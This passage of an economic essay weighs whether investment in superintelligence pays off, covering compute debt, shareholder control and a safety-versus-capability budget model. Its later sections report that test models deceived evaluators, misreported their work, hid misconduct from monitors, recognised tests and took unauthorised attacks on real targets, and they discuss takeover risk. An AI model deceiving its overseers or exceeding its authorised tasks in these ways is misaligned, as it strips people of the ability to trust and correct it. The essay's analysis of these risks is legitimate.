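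Patel objected that real geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. This is a good objection if the company knows when the geniuses will arrive. But if they arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, the company has to pay a year of bills without any income from them. Amodei added that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of computing in 2027 anyway.

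By his estimate, the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and might build around 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost several trillion dollars a year. He argues that a company should approach this level only as fast as its revenue allows, not that the total should stay small.

In hindsight, Anthropic could have afforded to spend more. Its annual revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), well above the roughly $26 billion that tenfold growth would have produced. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by the third quarter Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing, and that this spending was growing about fourfold a year. The fast revenue growth doesn't make the earlier caution a mistake, because revenue could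 have grown more slowly, and a bankrupt company can't profit from a superintelligence that arrives a year later.

### Building with borrowed money

Much of the industry has moved closer to the risk that Amodei described. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion in free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital projects. A year later, their combined free cash flow was negative $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Of the four largest data-centre operators, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. The four lost nearly $900 billion of market value after they reported their results, although their cloud businesses were growing fast.

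Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

Anthropic's borrowing shows how this can work for a company without a long record of profits. In late 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly that much debt financing the project. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which gains when more of these chips are sold, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic can't pay. The largest part of this protected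 debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last, pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near future. The deals support this, because investors agreed to much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the deals also tie the companies' finances together. If demand for AI collapsed and Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe lenders up to $29 billion just as its own chip sales fell.

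In November 2026 the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It warned that trouble in one part of the system could spread more easily to others, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Pension savers may own both the shares and the bonds without ever having chosen to invest in AI.

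Debt also shortens the time an investor can wait. Over a thirty-year horizon, a superintelligence that arrives in year eight is a success, but shareholders whose company went bankrupt in year four would get no return from it.

A society loses less than those shareholders, because the data centres get new owners. Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom to American railways. Companies eventually abandoned about 63% of the track in place at the 1916 peak, but mostly decades after building it. Income per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Chips don't last as long as railway track. About two thirds of the cost of a large AI data centre goes on computing equipment, and the rest on buildings and power connections. If the equipment loses 20% of its value each year and the rest loses 5%, a dollar of spending leaves 54 cents of usable assets after four years. After ten years it leaves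 27 cents, mostly in the buildings and power connections.

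## Who would receive the returns

A company can stay solvent until superintelligence arrives, build a system that does what its owners intend, and still earn little from it. Competitors may force its prices down, its founding documents may put other goals above profit, and a government may tax its profits or take over the company. Shareholders would keep what is left only if a society changed by superintelligence still recognized it as their property.

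### What competition leaves for the innovator

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. By his estimate, an innovator captures about 7% of the value at first, and imitation then shrinks that share by about 20% a year.

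A simple formula shows how the two numbers combine. Suppose an innovation creates the same benefit every year for ever, the innovator at first keeps a share α of it, and that share shrinks at a rate λ. At a discount rate r, each dollar of yearly benefit is worth 1/r in total, of which the innovator gets α/(r + λ). The innovator's share of the total is therefore

α × r/(r + λ)

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and r at 9%, this comes to 2.2%.

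An innovation can be a good investment even if the innovator keeps a low share of the returns. Nordhaus counted only profits beyond the normal return on capital, so innovators could keep 2.2% on top of recovering their costs. In a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, the median return was 25% a year for the innovator and 56% for society. But AI needs an unusual amount of capital, so the share matters more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies need 40 cents a year on each dollar invested to cover wear and a 15% return. At that rate, companies that put $1 trillion into chips and data centres would have to earn $400 billion a year after running costs.

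| Share of the value that the companies capture | Value AI must create each year | As a share of world output (about $120 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 trillion | 17% |
| 10% | $4 trillion | 3% |
| 33% | $1.2 trillion | 1% |

The first row is harsher than Nordhaus's finding because the $400 billion includes the normal return, which he excluded. Even so, at that capture rate, each additional $1 trillion of investment would require another $20 trillion of value a year.

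*Will all this AI investment pay off?* gave investors a 20% chance of being allowed to keep enough of the value their investment creates. If they instead always keep 2.2% of it, a trillion-dollar investment that creates a quadrillion dollars of value returns $22 per dollar rather than $1,000. The essay's other four conditions have a 10% chance of all holding, so the average return falls from about $20 per dollar to $2.20.

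Businesses that buy AI also compete with one another, so they may have to pass their savings on to their own customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who sees "zero financial payoff" from AI so far for American companies outside the technology industry. This could be because consumers are getting the gains, or because there have been few gains yet.

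### What a few months' lead is worth

Imitation may be much faster in AI than in Nordhaus's data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its makers can't charge much for it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, shows the gap falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

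The leader still has something to sell as long as it keeps moving. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that many people pay for the best closed model because each new one makes more valuable tasks possible. Suppose a company can charge only for what open models can't yet do, and is T years ahead of them. If the value that AI creates grows at a continuous rate g, the company can charge for at most

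1 − e^(−gT)

of that value.

| Growth in the value AI creates | Four-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 54% | 82% |
| Twofold a year | 21% | 41% |
| 20% a year | 6% | 13% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A short lead is therefore very profitable while progress is rapid but nearly worthless once it slows. If superintelligence runs into physical bottlenecks and output approaches a ceiling, the followers catch up and the leader's profits shrink, even though the technology is just as useful. The formula leaves out closed competitors, which may be only weeks behind. It also leaves out reasons customers might stay with the leader, such as a shortage of chips for running the free models.

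A short lead might also grow. Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity* suggests that a company a few months ahead could use its system to improve the system further and to buy up key resources before anyone else. Its competitors would then fall further behind each month. Private investors who had picked the leading company would do best in this scenario, but everyone else would have good reason to worry about which company it was.

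The right company to invest in may not exist yet. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* predicts that if a newcomer built AGI and had to buy everyone else's chips to run it, the chips' owners would make some money, but probably not much.

### What OpenAI promised its investors

OpenAI once warned investors on its website that they could lose everything, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. The company said they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI's operating agreement also ranked its mission above any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*.

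OpenAI capped its investors' profits too, with the excess going to the non-profit that controlled it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* recounts that Sam Altman had said the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" if it built AGI, meaning everything that anyone could ever reach. Altman thought it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that. The columnist Matt Levine put the cap at about $272 billion in total. Mowshowitz compares this with an estimate based on the economist Anton Korinek's work, in which AGI is worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world and OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. At that valuation, the cap would have limited investors to less than 1% of the company's value.

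OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every owner now holds ordinary stock, whose value rises with the company's. At the time of the change, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If these stakes stayed the same and the company were worth $30.9 trillion, the owners other than the Foundation would have nearly $23 trillion, more than 80 times the old cap. The actual amount would be somewhat lower, because the Foundation receives extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

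OpenAI argued that its cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If there are many such companies, competition will hold down profits and investors will gain little from the cap's removal. But if one company dominates, removing the cap will have moved trillions of dollars from a charity to shareholders.

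Shareholders still don't control OpenAI. The Foundation appoints the whole board, and directors must now balance shareholders' interests against the mission. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep control through a special class of stock. The Foundation would then have no financial reason to prefer a profitable decision. They also warn that a court could order OpenAI to give the Foundation more equity, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got a fair price for what it gave up.

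OpenAI's page about its structure no longer includes the warning to treat an investment as a donation. That part of the warning is out of date now that investors can hold normal shares, but it is still uncertain what money will be worth.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of the money went to the company, which issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale.

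The public can buy only Class A shares in Anthropic, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, holds another single share that lets it elect most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning in its October filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". One exception is that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

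Neither special share carries any right to profits, so the founders and the trust can't use them to take money from other shareholders directly, but they can decide how hard the company tries to make money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic commits itself to balancing its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its public purpose. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that each system is safe, and to "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Delaying a system for safety could lose the company the lead that shareholders' profits depend on, but it could also prevent a disaster in which they would lose their whole investment.

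The founders lose their share once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Shareholders would gain less from this than they might expect, because the trust would still choose most of the board and directors would begin serving staggered three-year terms, which makes them slower to replace (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also tells investors to expect no dividends, so for now they can profit only by selling their shares for more than they paid.

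Weak voting rights have not usually meant poor returns. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But most founders of the companies with multiple share classes presumably wanted the highest profits possible, and none had to decide whether to delay a superintelligence.

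The share price may limit returns more than the voting rules do. The market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion after its first day of trading. A buyer at that price would make $1,000 per dollar only if the company became worth $2 quadrillion, more than the low estimate of AGI's value to the whole world. If Anthropic reached the $30.9 trillion imagined for OpenAI, the buyer would make about $15 per dollar, or less if the company issued more shares. Early investors paid far less for the same share of the company.

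### What governments might take

Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A tax on the profits of superintelligence would apply only if the investment succeeded, and the government wouldn't refund investors after a loss, so the tax would hurt long shots more than safe projects. In the invented example with four futures, a dollar in superintelligence had a 20% chance of returning $20, and the payoff had to be at least $7.75 to match the power plant. If the government took 61% of that $20 and didn't tax the power plant, the two investments would be about equally good.

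A government could also take over the company. Educating Silicon suggests that superintelligence might be too much power to leave in private hands, and that under nationalisation the citizens of the leading country might get most of the value. An American saver would then lose as a shareholder but gain as a citizen, while a French saver with the same shares could lose as both. The United States Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but the amount would depend on the date of the takeover, because shares worth $2 trillion before a system is shown to work could be worth many times that a year later.

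Some proposals would decide in advance how the returns are divided. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely. A company that promised half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output ($1.2 trillion) would owe nothing on a profit of $500 billion and $1.9 trillion on a profit of $5 trillion.

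The promise is hard to keep in force. OpenAI's profit cap was a stricter version that would have required it to give away everything above the limit, but OpenAI dropped the cap before there was any windfall to share. Voluntary gifts at Anthropic may last longer because they involve shares that already exist. Its founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. Together these come to roughly 13% of the company, worth about $180 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

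Nick Bostrom's proposal for "open global investment" relies on ownership instead of gifts. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Foreign voters would then have a stake in the company's success, and a government that seized it would face more opposition. But people can buy shares only if they have savings. Dividing a $2 trillion company equally among everyone alive would give each person about $250 of stock. That is months of income for many of the people who most need a share of the gains, so they would get nothing unless governments or donors bought the stock for them.

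### Whether ownership would survive

There is a good argument that capital would matter more than ever once machines could make almost anything, although people often assume that money would stop mattering. Land, energy and chips would still be limited, and as long as many people and companies wanted them, prices would be a practical way to decide who got them. It would also be easier to turn money into results. A rich person who wants to build a great laboratory today has to recognise brilliant researchers and persuade them to come, but the owner of a superintelligent system could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. Meanwhile, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their chance to get richer, so whoever owned capital at that moment could stay ahead permanently.

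A share is worth something only if other people honour the owner's claim. Governments now have practical reasons to protect ordinary people's property, since they depend on those people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines replaced human labour, these reasons would weaken. The automation that is expected to make capital so valuable would therefore also make a small investor's claim to it less secure.

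For a pension saver, AI shares would bring a large and lasting advantage only within a fairly narrow range of political outcomes. If ordinary voters kept their power, they would probably spread the gains widely, and someone with $100,000 in AI shares might end up only a little better off than a neighbour with none. If a handful of people seized control, they would have little reason to respect the saver's holdings. The saver needs owners to be able to block redistribution but unable to seize one another's property. Rich democracies have kept roughly that balance for decades, so it is plausible, but it would have to survive the largest economic upheaval in history. Educating Silicon assumes that property rights and markets continue, because investment advice would be pointless otherwise.

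An investor can avoid some of this danger by selling before superintelligence arrives. If share prices rise as it approaches, the investor can take the profit while courts and money still work normally. But someone has to hold the shares when superintelligence arrives, and buyers will pay less if many people doubt that ownership will last.

### What the leaks mean for each investor

A private investor who accepts all this has a reason to own other assets as well as AI companies. Educating Silicon recommends investing in several AI companies, land and a broad mix of other assets, and staying able to sell quickly. It expects chip factories to rise in value for a while. It expects Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't make them, to lose all its value because a superintelligence could design the chips itself.

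A government can have reason to fund a project whose owners would keep little of the value it creates. Suppose a trillion-dollar project creates $10 trillion of value a year and its owners keep 2% of it. They receive $200 billion, half of the $400 billion they need to cover the yearly cost, so private investors would turn the project down even though society would get 25 times that cost. Economists use the same reasoning to justify public funding of basic research. But it applies only where private investment falls short, and in 2026 companies are already spending about a trillion dollars a year. A government has a stronger case for spending if investors pull back than for adding to what they spend now.

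A small country might get most of the benefit without helping to fund the research, because its citizens can buy superintelligent services if competition makes them cheap everywhere. Educating Silicon's list of investment ideas ends with a joking suggestion to be the Irish state and tax the winners. Both approaches fail if the leading country nationalises the technology and keeps it at home, so a small country's government might do better to seek treaties that guarantee access than to buy shares.

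Charitable funders have to ask who receives the benefits that investors don't capture. Lower prices help paying customers first, and a family without electricity may wait a long time for its share. Charities as a whole are also heavily invested in AI already. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund at Anthropic add about $180 billion. If AI companies succeed, these funds will grow enormously whether or not a malaria charity invests its own endowment in AI, and the charity will be better off having invested elsewhere if the companies fail.

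## Why returns depend on controlling the system

Whoever owns and controls a power plant decides when it runs. The plant may break down or lose money, but it has no goals of its own. A superintelligence would choose how to carry out its tasks, and it might pursue something its owners never intended. Shareholders, governments and charities would have profits to argue over only if the system kept producing them for people.

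### Hiring an agent that no court can punish

When one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, the agent may not do what the principal wants. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats AI alignment as a version of this problem, and gives the examples of shareholders who hire a chief executive and a car owner who hires a mechanic. The mechanic may prefer an expensive repair, and the owner can't tell whether the car needs it. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, a contract could make the mechanic do exactly what the owner wanted, even though their interests would still differ.

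Someone also has to enforce the contract. Suppose an agent can gain G by cheating, the principal catches cheats with probability q, and a court then imposes a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay if

qF > G

To deter a chief executive who could embezzle $10 million with an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be worse than losing $20 million. A superintelligence would be harder to catch and could gain far more by cheating. It might also face no penalty at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that it is unclear how fines or social disapproval could punish an AI agent. A court could fine the company that owns the system, but then the company would pay for the system's misconduct.

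*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) urges AI researchers to borrow the tools social scientists have developed for principal-agent problems, because adjusting rewards in training has not stopped AI systems from acquiring self-preservation goals. Many of those tools assume that a third party can enforce the terms of an agreement.

### Thompson's model

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, drops that assumption. Thompson imagines a system that gives human welfare no weight and whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy it or steal it. Thompson starts with a world in which governments can punish theft, then removes people's protections one at a time.

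In the first world, people will punish a theft if punishing it harms them less than tolerating it would. The system would rather trade than be punished, so when it expects punishment it buys the zinc, as a selfish but law-abiding company would.

In the second world, the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other territories and people can move their production there. If the system steals everything, it gets a large amount S once. People then leave, and it gets only a small amount s in each later period. It can instead skim a moderate amount T every period, which leaves people enough to make staying worthwhile. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it places now on one unit of zinc in the next period. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

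T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the system holds back as long as δ is at least 0.78.

In the third scenario, there is a single superintelligence and people have nowhere to flee. The same condition applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power gains more from taxing subjects than from plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since backups would let it last indefinitely. He also warns against a proposal to make AI systems easier to shut down by training them to care only about the near future, because a powerful system with a low δ would steal.

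In the last world, the system gets only one chance to deal with people and has no stake in what they produce later. Thompson adapts a model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and the system has to pay in advance if it wants more. It does so if

βE ≥ I

where E is what it gains from trading, I is what it gains from ignoring people, and β is its discount for the wait. If E is 50 and I is 40, β has to be at least 0.8.

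| Situation | What a patient superintelligence does | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | Buys the zinc | The market price |
| People can flee to rivals | Skims | No payment, but enough left to make them stay |
| One system, no escape | Taxes | No payment, but enough left to keep them producing |
| One chance to deal | Pays in advance | Payment for what they produce |

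Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if nobody can punish the system, nobody can leave, and the system is impatient. This is a useful reply to the view that a powerful, misaligned system would inevitably destroy humanity. But it offers little to investors, because in all four situations the system pays its funders no return and, at best, trades with them on the same terms as everyone else.

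### How much of the argument survives

The result depends on T being larger than s, meaning that people who keep their property are worth more to the system than people who have lost it. If the system could run the seized mines and power stations with its own robots, s might be larger. With s at 40 and T still at 30, δ would have to be at least 1.17, which is impossible, so even the most patient system would steal.

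Thompson's defence relies on comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, because its computing power would be worth more in tasks such as interstellar engineering. This suggests that people would still have useful work to do, but not that their work would be worth more than the resources they use. A hectare of wheat yields roughly $1,000 of grain a year, while solar panels on the same land could generate electricity worth tens of thousands of dollars. A system that needed more energy might therefore take the field even if the farmer's work was still useful.

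The dominance claim requires a superintelligence that can replace nearly everything other investments produce, but the closer a system comes to that, the less it would lose by dispossessing people. Thompson's protections are strongest while the system depends on mines, factories and power stations that people run, and they would weaken as robots took over the work.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient superintelligence, which would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a by-product, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way. But they would also need to own something that it wanted and couldn't take. He also accepts that his model of the patient ruler applies equally to enslavement. The system would give its slaves food, medical care and education as far as this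 raised their output.

Patience is also less certain than Thompson suggests. A system that could last forever may still expect its developer to replace it within months, and so have a reason to take what it can now. The bargain in the last world also has weaknesses. Billions of people would have to limit their production together, and the game ends before the superintelligence can take its payment back.

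### Splitting a budget between power and control

An investor who wants a return therefore has to pay for two things, a powerful system and control over it. Let k be capability spending and s now be safety spending, both from a fixed budget. If V(k) is the value of the system when its owners control it, and p(s) is the chance that they do, the expected return is

p(s) × V(k)

At the best split, moving a dollar from one use to the other makes no difference, so

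p′(s) × V(k) = p(s) × V′(k)

where p′ and V′ are what one more dollar adds to p and V. Dividing both sides by p(s) × V(k) gives p′/p = V′/V. The elasticity of p is the percentage by which p rises when s rises by 1%, which is s × p′/p, and the elasticity of V is k × V′/V. Substituting these gives

s/k = (elasticity of p)/(elasticity of V)

If 1% more safety spending raises the chance of control by 0.2%, and 1% more capability spending raises the value by 0.4%, the investor should spend half as much on safety as on capability.

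The elasticities usually change as spending rises. As an invented example, suppose the budget is $100 billion, p = s/(s + 20), and V is $1 trillion times the square root of k, with s and k in billions of dollars. Spending $20 billion on safety then gives a 50% chance of control.

| Safety spending | Capability spending | Chance of control | Value if controlled | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
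| $0 | $100 billion | 0% | $10.0 trillion | $0 |
| $1 billion | $99 billion | 5% | $9.9 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $10 billion | $90 billion | 33% | $9.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| $40 billion | $60 billion | 67% | $7.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | 78% | $5.5 trillion | $4.3 trillion |

The best split is $40 billion for safety and $60 billion for capability. At that split, the elasticity of p is one third and the elasticity of V is one half, so their ratio is two thirds, which equals the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. The system in the first row is the most powerful but earns no return.

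One more dollar of capability spending adds p(s) × V′(k) in expected value, which falls to zero as p does, however quickly V is rising. In the example, raising capability spending from $100 billion to $101 billion increases the value of a controlled system by about $50 billion. The expected gain is about $25 billion if the chance of control is 50%, but only about $500 million, half the extra spending, if the chance is 1%.

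The formula also helps a donor who can't choose the whole split. If companies were already spending $10 billion on safety and $90 billion on capability, another billion for safety would raise the expected return by about $204 billion, compared with $18 billion for capability. Unlike a shareholder, who has to accept the company's split, a donor can fund safety alone.

So far, capability spending has had no effect on the chance of control, but more powerful systems may be harder to control. If each 1% of extra capability spending lowers p by η%, the best ratio becomes

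s/k = (elasticity of p)/(elasticity of V − η)

With η at 0.25, the best safety budget in the example rises from $40 billion to about $52 billion. If η is larger than the elasticity of V, more capability makes the investment worse. Some spending serves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of safety research and helped make chatbots commercially useful. The formula also treats a loss of control as a return of zero, but it could be far worse for society.

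### Control in late 2026

Poor control can keep a product off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is part of what customers pay for, so greater capability seems to have made control harder in this case.

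In October the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its investigation of a more serious failure. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases.

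Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). In these tests, the model's answers about harm were a poor guide to what it would do, although asking an agent what it considers harmful normally tells a principal something about it.

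Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

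Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. He expects them to go more slowly and the risk to be much lower, though still exceptionally high. He has no mathematical model for these numbers and calls any figure a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years.

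Even a 50% chance of survival would not by itself ruin the private investor's calculation. Using 50% instead of the 80% in *Will all this AI investment pay off?* would lower the investor's chance of being paid only from 2% to about 1.3%. But preventing a takeover is a low standard for control, because a system could leave governments in charge and still lose its owners a great deal of money by misreporting its work.

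### The case that control is improving

Some of the best evidence that control is improving also comes from OpenAI. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model had written instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct into 2.15% of the monitored summaries of its own work. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27%, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

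In AISI's simulated tests, however, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its authorised task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers told the model that anything not specifically listed was off limits. Clearer instructions cost almost nothing, which supports the view that some control is cheap. Astra's higher rate also shows that a model can be more dangerous than its predecessor in one setting even if it is safer in everyday coding.

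The Mythos 5 failure may have been unusual too. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0–13%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. If the reason is awareness, the improvement might disappear outside the test.

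Other tests are more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging safety research. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way past a model's safety rules, up from minutes a few model generations earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The second result mostly concerns people misusing a model, rather than a model pursuing its own goals.

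In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). OpenAI's failure rate fell about eightfold, from 2.15% to 0.27%, but if its models did ten times as much work, the number of failures would still rise by about a quarter.

Delays have been short so far. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, though its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model. Such a delay does little harm to society, but it can do a lot to a company whose advantage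 over free models lasts only months. If the value AI creates grows tenfold a year, shortening a company's lead from four months to three lowers the share of that value it can charge for from 54% to 44%.

Alignment also made little visible progress during the wait for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's assessment, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that unchanged scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and alignment becomes harder as models improve.

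According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. But a superintelligence would need access to the outside world to run factories or earn its investors a return, and OpenAI expects alignment to matter more as models gain that access.

Investors should still pay for control if it turns out to be cheap. Suppose that in the $100 billion example, a 50% chance of control required $1 billion of safety spending instead of $20 billion. The best safety budget would fall from $40 billion to about $13 billion, and the chance of control would rise from 67% to 93%.

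## When the payoff is negative

In the $100 billion example, even cheap control left a 7% chance that the owners would lose control of their system. The calculation used a return of zero for that outcome, which is about right for a shareholder who has lost their stake. For a society, it could mean millions of deaths or the end of humanity. If that loss is large and likely enough, the project has a negative expected value, and putting more money into it makes things worse.

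### The break-even risk

Suppose that a superintelligence has a probability x of causing a catastrophe. If society gains G when the system works and loses L in the catastrophe, building it is worthwhile only if

(1 − x)G > xL

which is the same as x < G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the risk has to be below 10%.

Let p be the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence. The expected value of the effort is p × [(1 − x)G − xL]. Spending more on capability raises p, which helps if the bracketed term is positive, though perhaps by less than it costs. If the term is negative, every dollar that raises p does harm, so the best budget is zero.

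More spending may also raise x, for example by leaving less time for testing. The next dollar then adds

p′ × [(1 − x)G − xL] − p × x′ × (G + L)

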